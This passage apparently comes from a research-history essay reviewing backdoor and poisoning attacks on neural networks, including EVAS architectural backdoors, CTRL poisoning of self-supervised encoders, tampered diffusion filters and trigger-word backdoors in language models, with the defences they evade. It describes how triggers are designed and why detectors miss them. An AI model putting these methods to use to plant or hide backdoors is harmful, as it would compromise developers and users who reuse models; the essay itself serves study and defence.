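The same layout was the most vulnerable on all three datasets, so the weakness seems to lie in the layout. A gap of 22 points on CIFAR10, or 7 on CIFAR100, is harder to accept as a backdoor. The researchers trained a separate generator against each network, including ResNet18, which nobody had tampered with. If an attack works on such a network 60% of the time, most of its success has little to do with hidden behaviour.

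A better test keeps the generator fixed and retrains the network from new random parameters, because a real attacker would not have the developer's copy of the network. Attack success on CIFAR10 then fell to 64.6% for EVAS and 31.2% for ResNet18. The gap between them grew to 33 points, but one of the random layouts reached 45%, and on CIFAR100 EVAS led ResNet18 by only 5 points. EVAS therefore makes a network easier to fool, and the effect partly persists after retraining. "Planted weakness" describes this better than "backdoor", because ordinary networks have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

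Pang and colleagues hypothesise that certain combinations of operations form "shortcuts" that recognise triggers. They tested 32 close variants of the layout, and 28 had success rates below 65%. Changing one operation in the most vulnerable variant lowered its rate from 87% to 54%. The effect evidently depends on details of the layout, but the test does not identify a shortcut.

EVAS also evaded Neural Cleanse, and STRIP detected it no better than chance. Both defences look for one trigger that works on many images, so the changing triggers may explain both results even if the layout had no effect.

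### Architectural backdoors built by hand

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, June 2022) appeared a few months before the EVAS preprint and described a layout with a much clearer backdoor. The layout includes a direct path from the input image to a late layer of the network. Fixed calculations on this path respond strongly only when black and white pixels appear close together, as in a small checkerboard. The path adds almost nothing unless the checkerboard is present, when it adds numbers so large that they drown out the rest of the network. Training can't remove the detector because it has no adjustable parameters.

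After the researchers retrained the network from scratch on celebrity faces, the checkerboard still reduced its accuracy to chance, while a *BadNets* backdoor had disappeared. The EVAS paper says that the checkerboard attack needs poisoned training data, but Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained on clean data. With this attack, however, the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the network gives, and a reviewer can spot the unusual path from input to output. EVAS uses only standard operations, so an inspector would have much less to notice.

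Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tried to find a backdoored layout by automated search, using a modified version of DARTS and a fixed trigger. The trigger had too little effect to matter, and nearly all the backdoors vanished within a few rounds of fine-tuning. They concluded that a lasting backdoor needs a path that training can't alter. EVAS uses a generator that learns a new trigger for each image instead of relying on a fixed detector, so it does not refute this conclusion.

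The 2025 survey by Childress and colleagues divides architectural backdoors into four families: those designed by hand, added by the software that converts a model for use, produced by automated search, or made by combining these methods. Its main example of the third family is EVAS, which it describes as steering the search towards a dormant "shortcut" that a specific pattern activates. This description presents the EVAS paper's hypothesis as fact and overlooks that EVAS's triggers change.

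The survey contradicts itself about cases outside the laboratory. It reports that a scanner made by the security company Protect AI had checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, and raised 352,000 warnings about 51,700 models. The warnings cover many kinds of unsafe file, and only some concern suspicious layouts. Childress and colleagues call those layouts suspicious but unconfirmed in one passage, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them, yet in another they call them "the first confirmed examples" of backdoors added during conversion. The cautious reading fits the evidence better. On either reading, someone altered the models after training, so these are not real-world cases of EVAS.

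## Pre-trained encoders, language models and the alumni's later work, 2021 to 2026

The image encoders in the lab's 2018 experiments were trained on labelled pictures. Labelling is slow and expensive, so many newer encoders are trained on large unlabelled collections, often gathered from the web. Changjiang Li studied whether an attacker could plant a backdoor by adding a few pictures to such a collection. If so, an honest publisher could release a trojan model without knowing.

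### How an encoder learns without labels

In contrastive learning, the main form of self-supervised learning for images, the training program makes two altered copies of each picture. For a photograph of a truck, it might crop one copy and turn the other grey. It then adjusts the encoder to produce similar feature vectors for both copies. Many versions also push the vectors of different pictures apart. The encoder learns to disregard cropping and colour and to represent the truck. A developer can then train a small classifier on these vectors with relatively few labelled examples.

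Researchers had some reason to hope that self-supervised learning would resist tampering. It uses no labels, so an attacker cannot put a false label on pictures that carry the trigger, as in *BadNets*. Earlier studies had also found that self-supervised models were harder to fool with small pixel changes, and the first backdoor attacks on them either worked only on particular images or rarely succeeded.

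In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), Li, Pang and colleagues introduced CTRL, a much stronger attack, and presented it at the ICCV conference in 2023. The attacker takes pictures from the class he wants the model to choose, such as trucks, adds a trigger to each and gets them into the training data. He doesn't control the training or know which encoder the victim will use.

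The trigger has to survive cropping and recolouring. An earlier attack used a small patch, which a crop can easily remove. Li and colleagues used a faint, repeating colour pattern that covers the whole picture, so every crop contains some of it.

They explain the effect with a simple model. Suppose a truck picture x with the trigger r has the feature vector

f(x*) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r),

where x* is the altered picture and α is the trigger's share. Training rewards similarity between the vectors of two copies of x*, which it measures by multiplying them together. Part of the product compares truck with truck, and part compares trigger with trigger. The rest is

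α(1 − α) [f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺)],

where the plus signs mark the second copy. This part compares truck with trigger, and the encoder can increase it by giving the two similar vectors. A classifier that has learned to recognise trucks will then also answer "truck" when the trigger appears on a picture of a cat.

The factor α(1 − α) is largest when truck and trigger contribute equally, so a trigger can be too strong as well as too weak. In experiments, as the researchers strengthened the trigger in both the training and test pictures, the attack success rate rose to 100% and then fell to zero. With labelled training, the rate stayed near 100%.

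These are the attack success rates for three contrastive methods when 1% of the training pictures carried the trigger:

| Method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85.3% | 68.8% | 20.4% |
| BYOL | 61.9% | 42.3% | 37.9% |
| SimSiam | 74.9% | 83.9% | 39.2% |

The earlier patch attack succeeded between 33% and 53% of the time on CIFAR10 and at most about 10% of the time on the other two datasets. The paper's summary gives a success rate of at least 99% for CTRL, but that required a trigger five times as strong during the attack as in the training images. When the two strengths were equal, the rate in the same test was 36%.

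Fine-tuning the whole model, rather than training only a classifier, lowered the attack's success rate on CIFAR10 from 86.3% to 71.7%. The backdoor also reduced accuracy on a new task. When the researchers trained an encoder on CIFAR100 and a classifier on CIFAR10, the system correctly classified 55.7% of ordinary pictures but only 20.5% of those with the trigger. If the new task had no "truck" class, the system tended to choose a similar class, such as "bus".

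Li and colleagues conclude that self-supervised and labelled training are about equally vulnerable. Their results support this for tiny images. But on ImageNet-100, where they shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the attack failed more often than it worked, and the models classified fewer than half of the ordinary images correctly.

### Why older defences miss these backdoors

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared backdoors in labelled and contrastive training in a follow-up, *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. A network that trains on labels usually learns a trigger much faster than it learns to recognise trucks, and the feature vectors of poisoned pictures form a cluster separate from those of real trucks. In contrastive training, the network learns both at about the same pace, and the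 two sets of vectors mix.

Several defences depend on the differences that disappear in contrastive training. One flags the training pictures that a network learns fastest. When it flagged 1% of the data, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned pictures in labelled training but 2.4% in contrastive training. Fine-Pruning eliminated the backdoor from a model trained on labels by removing about 240 neurons, but had to remove nearly all the neurons from a contrastive model. STRIP, at a false alarm rate of 1%, caught 1.1% of the pictures with a trigger.

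The results for Neural Cleanse, which flags a model if its anomaly score is above 2, are less clear. With a patch as the trigger, the labelled model scored 4.57 and the contrastive one 1.09, so the training method made a difference. With the colour pattern, both were below the threshold, at 1.47 and 0.72. Part of CTRL's success against this defence therefore comes from its trigger.

Two other remedies worked better. The poisoned pictures mixed with the trucks but lay unusually close to one another, so the researchers removed the densest clusters from the training data and retrained the encoder. At the best setting of a fast clustering method, this removed 96.6% of the poisoned pictures and 10.2% of the clean ones, and the attack's success rate fell from about 98% to 13.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A different setting missed a fifth of the poisoned pictures, and the attack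 still worked 43.8% of the time.

The other remedy prunes the parts of a network that are most sensitive to changes in their input. A program can estimate this sensitivity from the parameters alone. Pruning lowered the attack's success rate to 14.3% and left clean accuracy at 80.4%, but only a narrow range of settings worked. This remedy is more useful to developers who reuse a downloaded encoder, because they seldom have the training data to filter.

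*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, January 2026) reviews research on attacks against encoders for images, graphs and combinations of data types, and against models that several parties train together.

### When the safeguard is also a download

Some developers protect a classifier by putting a filter in front of it. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, can serve as the filter because it learns to remove noise from pictures. The filter adds a little noise to each incoming picture and then removes it, which tends to erase small changes made by an attacker.

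Training such a model takes a lot of computing time. An early version of Li's next paper, *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024), mentions one that took more than two weeks to train on eight graphics processors. Developers therefore have good reason to download a trained filter from a stranger.

The published version, *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), shows that an attacker could tamper with that filter so that it fails on pictures with a trigger. The tampered filter still cleans other pictures almost as well as a genuine one, so a developer who tests it on ordinary pictures and standard attacks will notice little. The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the filter protects, although the attack was much weaker when the classifier was a vision transformer,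 a newer type of image network. The same problem could affect Wang's plan for a check at every stage of a system's life, because any check that relies on a downloaded model gives the developer another supplier to trust.

### Xi's work on graphs and prompts

Zhaohan Xi worked on graph neural networks, which might, for example, be used to predict whether a molecule is toxic from its atoms and bonds. *Graph Backdoor* (2020), by Xi, Pang, Shouling Ji and Wang, appeared at USENIX Security in 2021. In the same month as Xi's preprint, Zhang, Jia and colleagues at Duke University posted a similar idea in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020). Their trigger is a small group of linked items that the attacker adds to a graph. They called their attack the first of its kind, and Xi's paper cites it, so the two are best seen as parallel projects. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable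 Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites both papers, but the citations alone don't show that it used either one directly.

Xi's next major paper on backdoors was about defence. Many people adapt a language model by prompting it rather than fine-tuning it. To classify a film review, they add a prompt such as "the movie is ___" and let the model fill the blank with a word like "great" or "terrible". They may have only 16 examples of each class for finding a good prompt, and most older defences need more data than that to learn what ordinary text looks like.

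Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a defence called MDP, which checks each text as it arrives by hiding random words and measuring how the model's response changes. For example, an angry review might contain the trigger "cr", which makes the model answer "great". Hiding "cr" changes the response sharply, while hiding most of the other words has little effect because the trigger still dominates. The model's response to an ordinary review usually depends less on any single word.

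MDP needs a sensitive way to measure the change. It first runs the user's few examples through the model and stores, for each one, the probability of every word that could fill the blank. Each stored list a serves as a reference point, or anchor. For a new text with probabilities k, MDP computes the distance from each anchor,

D(k‖a) = Σ k(v) log [k(v) / a(v)],

where the sum runs over every word v in the model's vocabulary. It then hides part of the text, computes the distances again and compares the order of the anchors from nearest to farthest. It repeats this with different words hidden. If the agreement between the two orders varies by more than a threshold γ, MDP rejects the text. The user can also adjust the prompt so that hiding words in ordinary text matters less.

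The team tested MDP on a model called RoBERTa-large, with five attacks and five sets of short texts. They set each defence to reject about 5% of clean examples in the training data. These are the shares of texts with a trigger that each defence missed in the 25 combinations:

| Defence | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | 5.0% | 0% | 10.9% |
| ONION | 26.6% | 4.1% | 80.6% |
| RAP | 49.0% | 18.6% | 93.1% |
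| STRIP | 81.1% | 60.0% | 99.2% |

ONION looks for words that don't fit their context, and RAP adds a trigger of its own to see how the model reacts. Xi and colleagues' figures show that ONION missed fewer texts than MDP in three of the 25 tests, although they write that MDP missed the fewest in every test. MDP's advantage is still large, especially when the trigger is a natural sentence or a combination of words.

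The anchors account for much of this. When the researchers measured only how the model's confidence in its answer varied, MDP missed up to 83% of the texts with a trigger. MDP also did worse when the prompt consisted of ordinary words instead of adjustable lists of numbers, so people who write their own prompts would get much weaker protection. In one set of film reviews, the share of *BadNets* texts it missed rose from 5.6% to 22.6%, and the worst miss rate on any dataset was 38%.

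Xi and colleagues also proved that an attacker faces a trade-off, in a simplified case with one trigger word, one anchor and two possible answers. To escape detection in a text of n words, he must keep the change in the text's distance from the anchor, when the trigger is hidden, below about

γn / √(n − 1).

The limit is 3.3γ for a text of 10 words and 10.1γ for one of 101 words. Longer texts constrain the attacker less, because a randomly hidden word is less likely to be the trigger. The test texts averaged only 10 to 24 words, so the results provide little evidence about long documents. The tests also didn't cover models that write text, or attacks in which the prompt itself comes from a stranger.

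### What the alumni did next

At Binghamton, Xi has mostly left the subject of reused models. SUNY's *Zhaohan Xi* profile lists AI security and medical uses of language models as the main interests. Xi coauthored *CyLens* (2025), about language models that help analysts study cyber threats, with Jiacheng Liang, a current member of Wang's lab. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which tests how well language models do such work, cites the project. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) cites two more of Xi's papers, one on detecting network intruders and one from 2026 on digital health. In these projects the language model is mainly a tool for defenders or doctors.

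Li stayed closer to the theme, at least in work with the lab. Besides the paper on diffusion filters, the ALPS Lab page lists two relevant 2025 papers that Li coauthored. One is about training image generators while protecting the privacy of their training data, and the other is about keeping a language model's hidden instructions from leaking. The diffusion paper gives Li's affiliation as Stony Brook, so it is not evidence of a research programme at Palo Alto Networks.

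Ren Pang coauthored the diffusion paper, but under a Penn State affiliation. According to the lab's page, Pang and Xinyang Zhang are now at Amazon, and Tianyu Du, who worked on both CTRL and MDP, is at Zhejiang University. The page gives only their employers, so it doesn't show whether they have continued to work on backdoors.

### Other groups in 2026

Researchers outside the lab were still finding new ways to attack reused models. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied image models that developers adapt with a visual prompt, such as a border of pixels around each picture. The developer trains only the prompt and leaves the downloaded model, or backbone, unchanged.

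The attacker imitates this process by repeatedly training a border and then adjusting the backbone so that a trigger works with that border. The backdoor stays dormant until a developer trains a border for the intended task and the trigger appears. The attack succeeded 98.66% of the time on CIFAR10 with one common network. Unlike the lab's 2018 attack, it requires data similar to the developer's.

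Six defences were largely ineffective against the attack by Yang and colleagues, including Neural Cleanse and the pruning method that had worked against CTRL. Yang and colleagues compare their attack with BadEncoder, an attack on self-supervised image encoders, and with an attack on language models by Shen and colleagues, to explain what is new. Their attack is better described as parallel to the lab's work, since they don't present it as a development of that work.

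*The Ripple Effect*, by another group (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), examines what happens when a developer uses a trojan model for a task the attacker didn't expect. Rui Zhang (not the lab's Xinyang Zhang) and his fellow researchers planted backdoors in four language models and then trained new classifiers on top of them. In one test, the trigger word "Trump" made a model classify film reviews as negative. When the researchers reused that model to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, it put 99.88% of the entries containing the trigger under "Animal".

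They call such side effects backdoor complications. These can expose an attack, because a developer may notice that every text with a common name gets the same absurd answer. A rare trigger would be less likely to reveal the attack. The researchers showed that an attacker can suppress most of the side effects by training the model on several other tasks at once, with the trigger present and the labels correct. An extended version, *Backdoor Complications* (2026), reports the side effects in both single-task and multi-task attacks and treats them as a problem of the model supply chain.

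*The Ripple Effect* says that no earlier study had investigated these complications. Li's team had reported something similar for images in their 2023 paper, where most pictures with a trigger ended up in one wrong class after a change of task, but they did not study it further. *The Ripple Effect* cites neither that paper nor the lab's 2018 attack, so it too is parallel work.

Fine-tuning may even help an attacker. *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026) concerns backdoors that become active when a developer fine-tunes the image encoder containing them, so testing only the downloaded file could miss them.

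AIGIS, a project at Purdue University under James Davis, aims to protect the supply chain more directly. The National Science Foundation is funding it with a $410,000 *Collaborative Research* award to develop three kinds of tools. The first looks for malicious models that imitate the names of trusted ones, and the second stops model files from running harmful code when a developer opens them. The third traces how each model descends from earlier ones and looks for illicit changes.

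The award description doesn't mention Wang's group, although the award's aims overlap with the group's 2017 proposal for signed models. A record of a model's lineage might ease the number-format problem with signatures, but it would not reveal a backdoor already in the original model.
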